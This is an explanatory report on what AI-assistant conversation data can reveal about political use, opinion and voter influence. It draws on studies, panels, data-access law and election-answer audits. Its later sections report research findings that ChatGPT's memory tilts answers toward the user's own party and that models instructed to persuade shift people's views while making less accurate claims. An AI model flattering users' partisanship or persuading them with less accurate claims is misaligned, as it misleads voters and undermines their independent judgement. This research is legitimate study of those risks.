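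The partnerships began in February. Each team proposed research questions, and Anthropic's staff helped turn them into facets. The teams tested these on WildChat and revised them, then Anthropic's lawyers and privacy staff reviewed the final versions. Anthropic ran each study on about 250,000 conversations from April and May and gave the teams about 60 days to analyse the results. Unlike Anthropic's own researchers, the teams couldn't keep testing and revising their questions on Claude data, because every new set of results would have needed another privacy review.

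The contracts limited Anthropic's review to four subjects: users' privacy, information that could help people break its rules, its own confidential information, and research accuracy. Anthropic could not block a finding for being unflattering. It says it requested some corrections, all to descriptions of how its tool works. The teams were therefore fairly free in what they asked and concluded, but Anthropic had the final say over which results they received.

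Anthropic used that power to edit or remove clusters that described how people got around Claude's safeguards. These clusters contained 4.28% of conversations in the Stanford study, 3.85% in the Oxford study and 2.96% in METR's. In the Stanford study, 4.28% of 250,000 is about 10,700 conversations, more than eight times the number about elections or voting in Anthropic's sample of the same size before the midterms. Most of the withheld conversations probably had nothing to do with elections. But a study of how people evade Claude's election rules could lose the conversations it was about, so researchers would need at least a count of the conversations Anthropic withheld on each subject.

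### What a political study would need

None of the three studies was about politics, and a political study would need a different schedule. Anthropic published the pilot in August, about six months after it began, and by then only the Stanford team had finished its write-up. A team that sampled the week of the 2026 midterms and took 60 days to analyze the data could not have reported before January. That is soon enough to learn how people used Claude, but too late to warn voters about a common misunderstanding. Anthropic's staff published their pre-election figures in October, so the company gave the first account of its own product's role.

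Researchers could study an election by sampling conversations from the weeks before and after the result, as METR did with the release of a new Claude model. They could compare the two sets of conversations but not follow the same people, because Anthropic doesn't yet support studies that track users over time.

Comparing states would take a much larger sample. Anthropic found that 0.51% of conversations before the midterms were about elections. At that rate, researchers would need about 9.8 million conversations to get 1,000 about elections from each of 50 equally large states. Processing them would cost about $4,800 at Tamkin and colleagues' 2024 prices. Staff time is the bigger obstacle, but fixed-answer questions would reduce it because staff would check short tables instead of thousands of descriptions.

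Testing the questions would be harder. The version of WildChat that Zu used ends in July 2025, so a trial on it can't show whether Claude recognises the candidates in a 2026 primary or understands a new ballot measure. Researchers could write artificial conversations about these topics, but real people ask in ways researchers don't anticipate. A better test would use recent conversations from volunteers who agreed to let researchers read them.

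### Panels and donated histories

State of the Prompt draws on an opt-in panel of 73,852 people, but the figures from Rutgers University cover only the 65,689 adults. The other 8,163 are presumably minors or people whose age the researchers could not establish. A language model read the person's side of each conversation and chose the main subject from a list of 28.

Rutgers publishes only totals. Visitors can explore them in a dashboard or type in a question and get an answer based on them, but the site never shows or quotes a conversation. The totals can still be quite detailed, with comparisons of mothers and fathers, for instance, and breakdowns by the user's local hour. Unlike with WildChat, outsiders can't check the labels.

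With 3.4 million conversations, chance has little effect on the overall figures. What matters much more is who joined. Researchers can correct for some differences by weighting, which means counting people from under-represented groups more heavily. For example, suppose that half of ChatGPT's American users are under 35, but 70% of a panel's conversations come from that group. If politics makes up 6% of younger people's conversations and 12% of older people's, the panel's unweighted figure is 7.8%:

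0.7 × 6% + 0.3 × 12% = 7.8%

Giving each group its proper weight of one half raises the figure to 9%. The 7.8% was chosen to match Rutgers's figure, but the age groups are invented. Even when every label is right, the political share can depend this much on who is on the panel.

Weighting can't correct for a difference that researchers haven't measured. A woman appealing the loss of her disability benefit may refuse to join a panel because of what she has told ChatGPT. Giving more weight to other women of her age and income won't make up for her missing conversations if those women aren't appealing a similar decision. Panels therefore probably understate the most sensitive political uses. They could also overstate general political discussion, if people interested in public affairs are more willing to help with research.

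Researchers could test whether people who share differ from those who don't:

- They could ask everyone they invite how often they use AI for politics, then compare the answers of those who join with the answers of those who refuse.
- They could offer randomly chosen people different payments. If the higher payment brought in more people and the political share changed, the more reluctant people would evidently use ChatGPT differently.
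- OpenAI could run the panel's labelling instructions on a random sample of American conversations and publish the totals. This would be the most direct test, though it would need the company's cooperation.

In data donation, a related method, people download their existing records from a company and give them to researchers, as the 300 donors in *Bowling with ChatGPT* did. Because the conversations took place before anyone asked for them, people couldn't have changed how they wrote to suit the study. They could still have deleted some conversations before donating, or declined to take part because of what they had written.

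Donors can also supply information that no AI company has. Some of Zaman and Garimella's volunteers shared their Google searches and voting preferences. Outside researchers could use such data to study whether people who ask an assistant about a candidate also look for information elsewhere. But donors can consent only for themselves. If the veterinary nurse donated her history, she would be handing over her husband's residency application too. Researchers should therefore remove other people's details before storing the file, ideally on the donor's own computer.

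Researchers can study political use without the companies' records by running an assistant themselves. *How to Study Participant-GPT Conversations* (2025) describes a tool that lets them do this without building an assistant from scratch. They can use it to connect participants to an OpenAI model, limit the topics or set the tone, and download every message. They could give half the participants an assistant that cites official sources and the other half one that doesn't, which is impossible with records of past conversations.

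People may not bring their real problems to an assistant they know researchers are watching. Longer studies may reduce this concern because participants have time to get used to being observed. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), participants used an assistant run by the research team. They were told beforehand about the length of the study, the payment and the possibility of encountering persuasive material. Software alerted the researchers to sensitive or unsafe exchanges so that they could respond. This precaution is sensible, but it gives participants less privacy from the research team in the conversations where they may want it most.

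### Prompts sold to marketers

Political campaigns already buy this kind of research. Evertune, which helps companies appear more often in AI answers, reported in *What AI models are saying to voters ahead of the midterms* that in August 2026 people sent chatbots about 650,000 prompts a week about Republicans or Democrats and about 40,000 about the midterms. Orchestra, a public relations firm aligned with the Democrats, commissioned the study, and the Democratic strategist David Plouffe advised on it, according to NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems*. The study's advice to campaigns included building web pages around voters' problems, in the hope that chatbots would draw on them.

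NOTUS describes the 650,000 prompts as being about politics, but Evertune's category is narrower. A question about property tax or a visa might not mention either party.

Even for a narrow category, 650,000 is implausibly low as a national total. ChatGPT alone received 18 billion messages a week in July 2025. If a fifth came from the United States, 650,000 would be less than 0.02% of them. By comparison, conversations about elections or voting made up 0.51% of US Claude use before the midterms. Messages and conversations are different units, but that can't explain such a large gap.

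The figure may instead be a count within EverPanel, the data source behind it, which holds more than 150 million conversations. If those conversations cover a year, the panel collects about 2.9 million a week, and 650,000 prompts about the parties would be implausibly many. If they cover a month, it collects about 35 million a week, and 650,000 would be equivalent to about 2% of them. The count can't be converted into a share without knowing the period. Evertune's *Ground your strategy in what buyers actually ask AI* describes the panel as weighted to match "the actual composition of the internet", a population much harder to define than American adults.

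Evertune's *User Insights* describes EverPanel as a panel of 25 million people, over 300 times the size of Rutgers's, though "panel" can mean very different things in this industry. MFour, a market research company, says its members opt in to sharing their ChatGPT conversations, which it links to their demographics, location and purchases. It collected more than a million conversations in one month. Even with proper consent, a record that combines a person's political questions with their movements and purchases would make them easy to identify.

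Other companies collect conversations through browser extensions, small programs that people install to block advertisements or hide their location. An extension can replace the browser functions that carry messages between a web page and its server to copy every question and answer. The security firm Koi found eight extensions, with more than eight million users in total, that were secretly collecting AI conversations, according to The Decoder's *Security researchers catch "privacy" browser extensions siphoning AI chats*. One was a free VPN, a service meant to protect privacy, which kept collecting even when people switched the VPN off. The Hacker News (2026) reports that another firm, Secure Annex, also found the practice in well-known extensions, including one with a million users from the analytics company Similarweb.

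The data collected from people can be very different from what they agreed to share. MFour's *What AI Conversation Theft Means for Market Research* describes extensions that asked for permission to collect "anonymous, non-identifiable analytics data" and then took complete conversations every 30 minutes. MFour competes with companies that get data this way, so it has an interest in drawing attention to such cases.

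The AI expert Lee Dryburgh ran 205 searches on a marketing platform's database and found full conversations containing names, birth dates and immigration status, according to SC Media's *Expert flags misuse of AI chatbot messages*. The database replaced each user's name with a code, much as AOL did in 2006. A critic accused Profound, a company in the same business as Evertune, of obtaining conversations through extensions. Profound called the claim "absurd" and said all its data is opt-in and complies with privacy law, according to Briefly's *Your AI conversations are a new treasure trove for marketers*. Neither report shows how EverPanel gets its conversations.

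Chatbot websites can leak data as well. *Penny for Your Prompts* (Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues, 2026) examined 42 of them and found that 21 sent conversation titles to outside tracking companies, and nine sent the user's exact words. Many also sent users' email addresses, which would let a tracker connect a title such as "Appeal against deportation" to a person.

Data from browser extensions covers several assistants, and researchers can use it without any AI company's permission. But it usually leaves out phone apps, and people who install extensions such as free VPNs are not typical voters. Researchers would also need to read the exact wording that users accepted. If it covered only analytics, those users never agreed to a study of their politics, and buying their conversations would reward whoever took them.

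### Does European law give researchers access?

The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a right to request data from very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. On August 31, 2026, the EU added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). ChatGPT is the first generative AI service in this group, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply (Pinsent Masons, *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*).

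Under Article 40 of the act, researchers apply to a national regulator, which for OpenAI is Ireland's. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, show that they can protect the data, and publish their results free of charge. They must also show that they need the data to study a "systemic risk" in the EU or what a company does about one. Under the act, these risks include harm to elections and civic debate, so a study of wrong answers about voting in France's 2027 presidential election could qualify. A study of the US midterms could qualify only if it also concerned a risk in the EU.

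It is less clear how much of ChatGPT the right covers. In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) describe the new duties, including data access, as applying to ChatGPT's search function, and note that its 159.1 million users are only part of ChatGPT's total. The Commission described ChatGPT more broadly, as a "hybrid service" that counts as a search engine because it responds to users' prompts, "including by searching the web", according to Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026).

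A right of access limited to search would cover many questions about elections but miss many of the requests for help with paperwork, which make up a large part of political use. ChatGPT will probably search the web if someone asks when the polls close, but it may answer without searching if someone pastes in a letter about a disability benefit and asks what it means. The right would also leave out assistants that the EU hasn't designated, so researchers could not compare ChatGPT with all of its competitors.

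Even where the right applies, OpenAI could ask the regulator to change a request if it doesn't have the data, or if sharing them would create serious security problems or expose trade secrets, but it would have to suggest an alternative. It could reasonably offer to run the researchers' questions on its own servers and release only totals, as Anthropic did in its pilot. Unlike in that pilot, a regulator rather than the company would decide whether the study went ahead.

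### Should companies have to report political use?

Lawmakers could also require companies to publish regular figures on how people use their assistants, whether or not a researcher has applied for data. The DSA already requires transparency reports, though these mostly concern how companies moderate content. In the United States, the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which senators introduced in 2022, would have required social media companies to share data with approved researchers. It applied to platforms where users see each other's posts, so it would not have covered most conversations with an assistant. A similar law for AI companies could require each of them to publish the share of conversations that are political, with error rates, and to use the same definition and counting rule as the others.

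Judging by their experience with sharing data, companies may object that doing it safely takes time and money, and that the results could reveal confidential business information or help people evade safeguards. They can also cite their users' privacy, as OpenAI did when it fought the order to hand over 20 million conversations.

These are good reasons not to release conversations, but weaker reasons not to publish a few national totals, which OpenAI, for example, could add to Signals. The business objection is also hard to defend because both companies publish shares for work and other commercially important uses. Checking the figures would be harder, since a company could choose a labelling model that labels few conversations as political. Regulators could require the company to run the same model on WildChat and publish the labels, as OpenAI did for its 2025 study, so that outsiders could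 at least see what is counted as political.

A more serious problem is that a government would be making companies sort citizens' private conversations by political content. Once the system existed, officials could ask for finer categories, such as questions about protests in a particular city. The law could limit reports to a few broad subjects, forbid local statistics and have an independent body set the definitions. Those limits would protect people much less in a country where the government controls the courts.

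## Can usage data measure public opinion?

Prompts to AI assistants are good evidence of which political subjects people are dealing with and what help they need, but usually poor evidence of what they think. Suppose a city proposes to cap rents, and conversations about the cap triple. The increase shows that people are giving the subject more attention. If many of them ask whether the cap covers basement flats, their questions also show an information need, something people want to know and can't easily find out. Neither the increase nor the questions show whether people want the cap, because landlords and tenants both have reasons to ask.

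Mia Taylor, the Los Angeles County voter who photographed her ballot, describes herself as a liberal Democrat, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. A researcher could not learn that from her request for voting advice.

Attention is the easiest of the three to measure, and the published figures move roughly as expected. Rutgers University finds that political conversation in its ChatGPT panel follows the news from week to week. In the Claude data from spring 2026, Free Systems found that the end of tax season changed the share of tax conversations about twice as much as a primary changed the share of political ones. More people file taxes than vote in primaries, and a tax return raises more questions than a ballot, so this difference doesn't show that Americans care twice as much about taxes as about who represents them. Someone who made up her mind about abortion thirty years ago may also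 vote on that issue alone and never ask an assistant about it.

### How few people state a view

Zu's models score a user's ideology only if the user expresses a position. The table shows how often users do so and where their positions fall. The left and right figures are percentages of the conversations scored on that scale, and the rest of those conversations are near the centre.

| Corpus | Political conversations with a stated view | Economic left | Economic right | Social left | Social right |
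|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 8.2% | 36.9% | 22.1% | 26.4% | 34.0% |
| LMSYS-Chat | 10.6% | 29.9% | 13.0% | 18.9% | 42.9% |
| ShareChat | 27.8% | 35.4% | 12.1% | 13.7% | 34.1% |

These figures don't establish that AI users lean left on economics and right on social questions. In WildChat, the 36.9% that lean left on economics is a share of only the 7,980 conversations with an economic score, out of 104,597 political conversations. Out of every 1,000 political conversations, about 28 lean left on economics, 17 lean right, 31 are near the centre and 924 have no economic score.

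Without any assumptions about those 924, the share of political conversations whose users lean left could be anywhere from 2.8% to 95.2%. The true share is probably not near either end, but narrowing the range requires an assumption about people who didn't give their views. The simplest assumption is that they think like the people who did. Zu gives a reason to doubt this, finding that conversations with stated views are longer, more public and more sensitive to events. Even after adjusting for length, language, type of model, subject and purpose, Zu finds that ShareChat's political conversations are 16.9 percentage points more likely than WildChat's to contain a stated view.

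Combining the corpora doesn't solve the problem. ShareChat supplies 3% of the conversations but 35% of those with stated views, so the combined figures would depend heavily on which conversations people chose to share.

The three corpora also give different results. On social questions, the right leads the left by about 8 points in WildChat and 24 points in LMSYS-Chat, although the same model scored both. LMSYS-Chat's users came to a site for testing models, and some may have typed provocative statements to see what would happen. That would help explain why 30% of its social scores are extreme, compared with 13% in WildChat. It would also mean that some users don't hold the views they stated.

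Scores near the centre are hard to interpret too. Zu's instructions allow a score of 0 for a clear centrist, but also tell the model to give 0 when a message contains no evidence of the user's position on a scale. A user who attacks immigration without mentioning the economy could therefore count as an economic moderate, which would make people look more moderate than they are.

People in a region can ask a lot about politics without often saying what they think. Sub-Saharan Africa has the highest share of political conversations in WildChat but a relatively low share with stated views. People can also reveal opinions by arguing with an answer. In 80% of disputes over ChatGPT's political answers in the Rutgers panel, users mostly asserted a view they already held. But only 19% of political conversations contained any reaction to an answer, so counting these disputes would add little.

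Anthropic surveyed Americans about AI, and only 15% said they trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. That figure would be very hard to get from people's conversations with AI, since someone who distrusts an AI company has little reason to mention it while asking for help with homework.

### Who is missing?

Chatbot data leave out the half of American adults who don't use chatbots. Among those who do, only about 42% said they used them to search for information, according to a Pew survey cited in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026).

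Each company's data also reflect who uses its product. Computer and mathematical tasks made up 35% of Claude.ai conversations in February 2026, according to Anthropic figures that Zu cites, so Claude's users are probably more technical than most Americans.

Usage data also gives more weight to frequent users, whereas an opinion poll counts each person once. In Verasight's September 2025 poll, 14% of adults said they used language models to learn about politics several times a week. If that means three times a week, and the less frequent users' answers are roughly accurate, this 14% would account for nearly three-quarters of all such use.

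Weighting can correct some of these differences. Suppose 1,000 of a city's 10,000 voters ask an assistant about the rent cap and say whether they support it. Suppose also that researchers know everyone's age and party, which they would normally need a panel to find out.

| Group | Voters | Asked and gave a view | Support among those who asked | Support among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger Democrats | 2,500 | 500 | 80% | 60% |
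| Younger Republicans | 2,000 | 200 | 50% | 30% |
| Older Democrats | 2,500 | 200 | 60% | 40% |
| Older Republicans | 3,000 | 100 | 30% | 10% |

Of the 1,000 people who asked, 650 support the cap, or 65%. But half of them are younger Democrats, who make up only a quarter of the voters. Giving each group its proper weight brings the estimate down:

0.25 × 80% + 0.20 × 50% + 0.25 × 60% + 0.30 × 30% = 54%

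The cap still appears to have a majority. In fact, only 36% of voters support it, because people who didn't ask are 20 points less supportive in every group. Perhaps most of the people who asked are tenants facing a rent increase. The remaining error is:

share who did not ask × difference in support = 0.9 × 20 points = 18 points

The error doesn't depend on the size of the city. With ten million voters and the same proportions, researchers would have a million opinions and still get 54%. Weighting by whether people rent would help if renting explained the difference, but researchers would have to think of adjusting for it and have data on who rents.

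Opinion polls have a similar problem, because people who answer them may differ from people who don't. But pollsters choose whom to contact and usually ask about many subjects, so a person's interest in the rent cap has only a limited effect on whether they take part. Interest in the subject is often why a person appears in usage data. Researchers could measure the difference by surveying a whole panel about the rent cap, including members who never asked an assistant about it. Zu similarly recommends linking conversations to surveys and panels.

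### What happened with search data

Researchers faced the same questions about search queries more than a decade earlier. Many people hide racist attitudes from pollsters, so Stephens-Davidowitz (2014), in *The cost of racial animus on a black candidate*, used Google searches to estimate how many votes Barack Obama lost because of racial prejudice. He calculated the share of searches containing a racial slur in 196 media markets, the regions that advertisers use for local television. He used searches from 2004 to 2007, before Obama became the nominee, so that hostility to his candidacy would not affect them. He then compared Obama's share of the vote in each market with that of John Kerry, the previous Democratic nominee.

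Obama did worse than Kerry's 2004 results would predict in places where people searched more often for a racial slur. Stephens-Davidowitz estimated that prejudice reduced Obama's share of the national vote by 4.2 percentage points in 2008 and 4.0 points in 2012. These estimates are 1.5 to 3 times as large as those from surveys.

How often people in a place search for a term can indicate their attitudes, even if some individual searches are misleading. The rate of searches for "God" explains 65% of the variation between states in belief in God, even though the top related search was for the video game *God of War*. Similarly, an unusually high rate of questions about evictions in a state could indicate a housing problem there, even if some of the people asking are law students.

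The size of the effect on Obama's vote is disputed. The New Republic's *How Many Votes Did Racism Cost Obama?* argues that much of the pattern came from older political trends. Democrats had been losing ground in Appalachia for years, and western states, where the slur was less common in searches, tended to swing towards the party that didn't hold the presidency. Ohio County in West Virginia moved towards the Republicans by an average of 4.9 points per election from 1992 to 2004, and by 5.0 points in 2008. A weaker version of the pattern appears even for Kerry and Michael Dukakis, who are white.

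Stephens-Davidowitz reports that his result holds after controlling for long-term trends in Democratic voting, and that searches for the slur don't predict changes in the vote for House Democrats. The New Republic accepts that racism may explain some of Obama's losses in Appalachia, but not that it lost him millions of votes. So the study is good evidence that private queries can reveal attitudes that surveys miss, but weaker evidence of how many votes those attitudes changed. Stephens-Davidowitz told WNYC Studios that he didn't think polls were in danger of "going out of business".

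Google Flu Trends shows the risk of treating queries as a direct measurement. It used searches to estimate the share of doctor visits that were for flu-like illness. Google had chosen the search terms by comparing 50 million candidates with 1,152 data points, so some would match by coincidence. Searches for high school basketball, for example, rise in winter, as flu does. Google removed the obvious coincidences, but by early 2013 the tool was predicting more than twice the share that official reports showed. From August 2011 to September 2013, its estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks.

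Changes to Google's search engine were a likely cause. Google had begun suggesting related searches and showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms, which could increase searches about flu even if flu cases didn't rise. Official figures that were three weeks old predicted current flu levels better than the tool did. Combining the two worked better still, with less than half the tool's average error.

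AI companies change their products too. *Claude Will Add State-Based Voting Answers and Official Results* (EconoTimes, mid-October 2026) reported that Claude would start answering questions about polling places and voter identification later that month. The share of Claude conversations about elections rose roughly tenfold between Anthropic's earlier sample and Election Day, and this change was planned for the same period. The election surely explains most of the rise, but some people may have asked because Claude offered the answers. To separate the two effects, Anthropic could give the new feature to a random group of users first and compare how often they and other users ask about voting.

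The flu tool's errors were at least easy to find, because official figures were published every week. Researchers who estimate opinion from prompts should likewise check their estimates against polls and election results before relying on them where neither exists. Repeating the Obama study with AI conversations would be difficult because Anthropic withholds figures for small places, and comparing 50 states gives much less evidence than comparing 196 media markets.

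### What could governments learn?

Usage data are better suited to finding out what people don't understand than to measuring public opinion. There appears to be no public example of a government changing a rule, form or website because of what people asked AI assistants, so these uses are still proposals.

The closest finding is Anthropic's from the 2026 midterms, that people were much more likely to want help deciding in judicial races and on ballot measures than in better-known contests. Election offices could respond by writing plainer summaries of ballot measures and publishing more about judicial candidates. They should first check whether voters lacked the information or had found it and still wanted help weighing it, because a longer voter guide would help only if they lacked it.

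Election offices could also learn which voting rules confuse people. A company could classify questions about voting under a few fixed headings, such as identification, registration deadlines and returning a postal ballot, and publish weekly totals for each state. If questions about identification doubled in one state but not in its neighbours, officials could check whether a new law or a badly worded letter had caused the increase. The totals would have to come out quickly for officials to clear up confusion about a deadline before it passed.

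Agencies would need to compare the number of conversations about each benefit form with the number of people who apply using it. Suppose 4,000 conversations concern a form with 200,000 applicants, and 900 concern a form with 10,000. The first form gets 20 conversations per 1,000 applicants and the second gets 90, so the agency should look at the second form first. To rewrite it, the agency would also need to know which part people ask about.

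In Zu's benchmark, someone who could not transfer their social insurance online asked how else to do it. Such a question can be a sign of a gap in official information. One question proves little, but if hundreds of people asked it, the agency could add the instructions to its web page.

Officials might also want to know which rumours people are checking. A company could count how many users ask whether a particular claim is true, such as that a polling place has closed. But people who ask about a rumour don't necessarily believe it, and people who are certain of it may never ask. The count could also rise because many people first heard the rumour when officials denied it. It would help officials decide which claims to investigate, but they couldn't use it to estimate how many people believe them.

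All these uses risk helping mainly people who already have help. People who can't use a chatbot, or don't know they qualify for a benefit, won't appear in the totals. Agencies could compare these totals with questions from call centres, offices and libraries. A subject that comes up there but not in AI conversations would suggest who is missing from the AI data.

### Could others misuse the totals?

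Campaigns that already buy research on chatbots could use these totals too. In July 2026, for a study with Orchestra, Evertune ran 63,000 prompts about national issues and the Georgia Senate race between Jon Ossoff and Mike Collins through six AI products to test what answers voters get. Totals of real users' questions would also show what voters want to know. If a campaign learned that many people in a county misunderstood the registration deadline, it could correct the mistake among its own supporters and leave its opponents' supporters confused.

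One reply is that campaigns already learn far more about individual voters from polls and voter files than they could from a national total. Publishing the figures to everyone also lets election officials correct a misunderstanding before anyone exploits it. These are good reasons to publish national figures, but weaker reasons to publish daily figures for a county, where a campaign could act faster than an election office.

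Governments that punish dissent are a greater danger. If published figures showed a sudden rise in questions about protests in one city, the police could prepare to stop a demonstration without identifying any individual. No minimum group size prevents this, because the group itself is the target. Companies should probably not publish local figures on subjects like this in countries with such governments, even if researchers lose some useful data.

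Organised users could also inflate the count for a topic. Suppose Americans have 100 million conversations a week with an assistant, and 100,000 of them concern a gun licensing bill. If an advocacy group gets 5,000 members to start 20 conversations each about the bill that week, the number about the bill doubles. Campaigns used similar tactics on Twitter to make it look as if their candidates were attracting attention.

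Counting people instead of conversations would make this much harder. If 90,000 people had asked about the bill, the group's members would raise the number to only 95,000. A group could still create fake accounts, but companies could look for batches of new accounts asking nearly identical questions. Researchers could also check whether the same topic rose on other assistants and in Google searches. Groups would be more tempted to cheat if officials treated the totals as a measure of public demand, which is another reason to use them to find confusing forms rather than to judge which policies people want.

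Companies can choose to publish figures that make them look good. Anthropic has an interest in reporting that very few people ask Claude whom to vote for, and outsiders can't easily tell which other questions its staff examined and left out. In its 2026 pilot with outside researchers, however, Anthropic limited its own power over the findings and released the aggregate data from each project. Panels such as the one at Rutgers provide a partial check, though none has a random sample of a company's users. Companies could make selective reporting harder by announcing their definitions, questions and publication dates before an election and then publishing every result. If they later changed a definition, they could report the figures under both versions for a few months so readers could tell a change in what people asked from a change in how the company counted it.

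## Can usage data show whether AI influences voters?

An AI assistant changes someone's vote only if that person asks it something relevant, gets an answer that favours one side, believes it, still believes it on voting day, and votes differently as a result. Conversation records contain the question and the answer. They show whether the user believed the answer only if she happens to react to it, and they can't show how she voted. Usage data alone therefore can't show whether AI influences voters, but they can show how often users ask relevant questions and get answers that favour one side.

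Most political questions don't invite the assistant to take a side. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports that the political scientist Jonathan Nagler studied conversations from WildChat and from xAI's assistant Grok, and found that people asked for facts much more often than for judgements. But factual answers can also decide how someone votes, so it matters which facts people get and whether those facts are right.

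### Does the answer favour a side?

Princeton's audit measured how ChatGPT's memory changes the political slant of its answers. From October 31 to November 3, 2026, 160 volunteers in states with competitive Senate races installed a browser extension that sent prepared questions through their own accounts. The questions covered the Senate candidates' positions, the current administration, local election news and whom to vote for. Two AI models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side) and were not told whether memory was on.

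ChatGPT rarely gives the same answer twice, so CITP repeated each question in both memory settings to separate the effect of memory from ordinary variation:

memory effect = average gap in slant between answers with and without memory − average gap between answers with the same setting

The effect was 0.12 standard deviations, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. On average, memory moved answers 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party. When asked for voting advice, ChatGPT told people outright how to vote in only 2 of 576 answers, both with memory on. The slant came mostly from what the answers emphasised, since the researchers found no substantial differences in sources or tone.

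An average shift of 0.1 points could mean that every answer moves slightly or that a few move a lot, such as one answer in 30 moving three points while the rest stay the same. In one example, a Michigan Democrat who cared most about protecting democracy got a neutral answer with memory off. With memory on, the answer scored −3 and recommended the Democratic candidate. Rare large shifts like this would probably matter more to voters, because few people would notice a tenth of a point.

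Answers slanted towards the user's own party are more likely to strengthen that user's preference than reverse it. In an evenly divided electorate, the effects on the two parties would also largely cancel out, although both sides could become more partisan.

CITP's results are preliminary, and political scientists rather than voters chose the questions. The volunteers could also hide any part of an answer before sharing it. This protected their privacy but may have removed some of the most personalised passages, which were the most likely to show an effect.

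### Is the answer right?

A wrong answer about a deadline can keep someone from voting without changing their political views. Innovating for the Public Good's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026) describes a test of seven AI products using questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics contained a wrong or outdated fact, but only 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example by causing them to miss a deadline or go to vote on the wrong day.

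Other tests give very different error rates:

- Kevin Greene of Princeton found that most answers about when, where and how to vote, and who could vote, were accurate about 92% to 95% of the time, Bode and Groome report.
- Nix (2026), in *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help*, reports a study in which nearly a third of voting answers were incomplete or outdated.
- The British think tank Demos found misinformation in response to 34% of its questions about three Scottish constituencies, according to the newsletter Anchor Change.
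- Wilkins (2026), in *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit*, reports a review of 3,000 AI-written voter guides that found error rates as high as 48%.

These results may conflict less than they appear to. An answer can be incomplete without being false, and a voter guide contains many facts, any of which could be wrong. If each guide contains ten facts, and each fact has a 94% chance of being right, about 46% of guides will contain at least one error.

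Usage data could show how many of these errors reach voters. In the test of seven products, Claude was wrong or outdated on one voting question in three, Copilot on one in four and ChatGPT on one in ten. The other four averaged about 7%, assuming each product supplied the same number of answers. Far more Americans use ChatGPT than Claude, so a typical voter probably faces an error rate closer to 10% than to the test's overall 13.9%. Anthropic told NPR that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its API, but the testers said they got comparable results on the web version.

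Averages can also hide worse service for some groups. The products failed to answer 32% of voting questions in Spanish and 14% of the same questions in English.

### Do people believe the answers?

Users rarely check political answers within the conversation. A Rutgers University working paper on verification found that users asked for evidence in 0.22% of political conversations and introduced an outside source in 0.36%. If the paper covers all of the panel's roughly 265,000 political conversations, those percentages equal about 580 and 950 conversations.

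These figures are weak evidence that people believe what they read. Someone who doubts an answer can check it elsewhere online, ask a friend or ignore it, and none of this appears in the usage data. Some users may also not have asked for evidence because ChatGPT had already supplied links.

People's own accounts of influence are also hard to interpret. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the British survey after the 2024 election, 40% of those who had used chatbots for political information said this had affected their intention to vote. Most of them said it had encouraged them to vote. But people are often poor judges of what influenced them, and some may have intended to vote anyway.

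Experiments can measure belief directly by testing people before and after they use an assistant. In the first of the UK AI Security Institute's trials, 1,147 people researched two of four political subjects, using either a chatbot or a search engine. They rated their agreement with true and false statements on all four subjects before and after doing this research.

Both groups became better at telling true statements from false ones, by almost the same amount. Research improved the measure by 0.26, and using a chatbot instead of a search engine added only 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.13. Luettgau and colleagues treat differences this small as negligible, but the interval allows for a chatbot advantage of up to half the gain from research, or a disadvantage of up to about a third of it. The chatbot group finished in roughly 18 minutes, about two minutes sooner than the search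 group.

A further 1,711 people used GPT-4o with its normal instructions, with instructions to support whatever they already believed, or with instructions to argue for a randomly chosen side. Gains in knowledge did not differ measurably between the three groups. A model that argues for random sides will push some people towards the truth and others away from it, and these effects can cancel out, so the result doesn't show that a biased assistant is harmless.

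Researching the four subjects also moved people towards more progressive views, by about the same amount whether they used chatbots or search engines. An assistant can therefore change someone's opinion without influencing her more than the websites she would otherwise have read. The results may be different now, because the trials used older models, most of which could not search the web, and search engines today often include AI summaries.

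How much people learn also depends on how they use the assistant. In *Learning Through Dialogue*, Furniturewala, Yeo and Jaidka (2026) studied 397 political conversations and tested participants' knowledge before and after each one. Fuller explanations were linked to larger gains in knowledge only to the extent that they were linked to greater user engagement, which the researchers measured from signs of reasoning and reflection in what people wrote. Public corpora such as WildChat don't include such tests, so researchers can see that someone received a long explanation but not whether they learned anything.

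### How persuasive can an assistant be?

An assistant can change opinions substantially if someone instructs it to persuade. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), UK adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, for nine minutes on average. The researchers measured agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale and compared people who had a persuasive conversation to those who did not.

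The most persuasive model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, shifted people's views by 11.8 points. An August 2024 version of the same model shifted them by 8.6, so an update can make an assistant considerably more persuasive without changing its name. Instructing models to use facts and evidence raised the average effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points, while giving them information about the user added only about 0.4. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

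People appear harder to persuade about well-known candidates. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested short conversations about the 2024 US presidential election, national elections in Canada and Poland, and a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs. In the US experiments, a conversation of about six minutes shifted support by nearly four points on a 100-point scale, according to the psychology news site PsyPost.

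Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's persuasive effect remained after a month, and Lin and colleagues found that about a third of the effect they measured remained after more than a month. An assistant that persuades someone in September may therefore still have some effect in November, but less than one that persuades her while she fills out her ballot.

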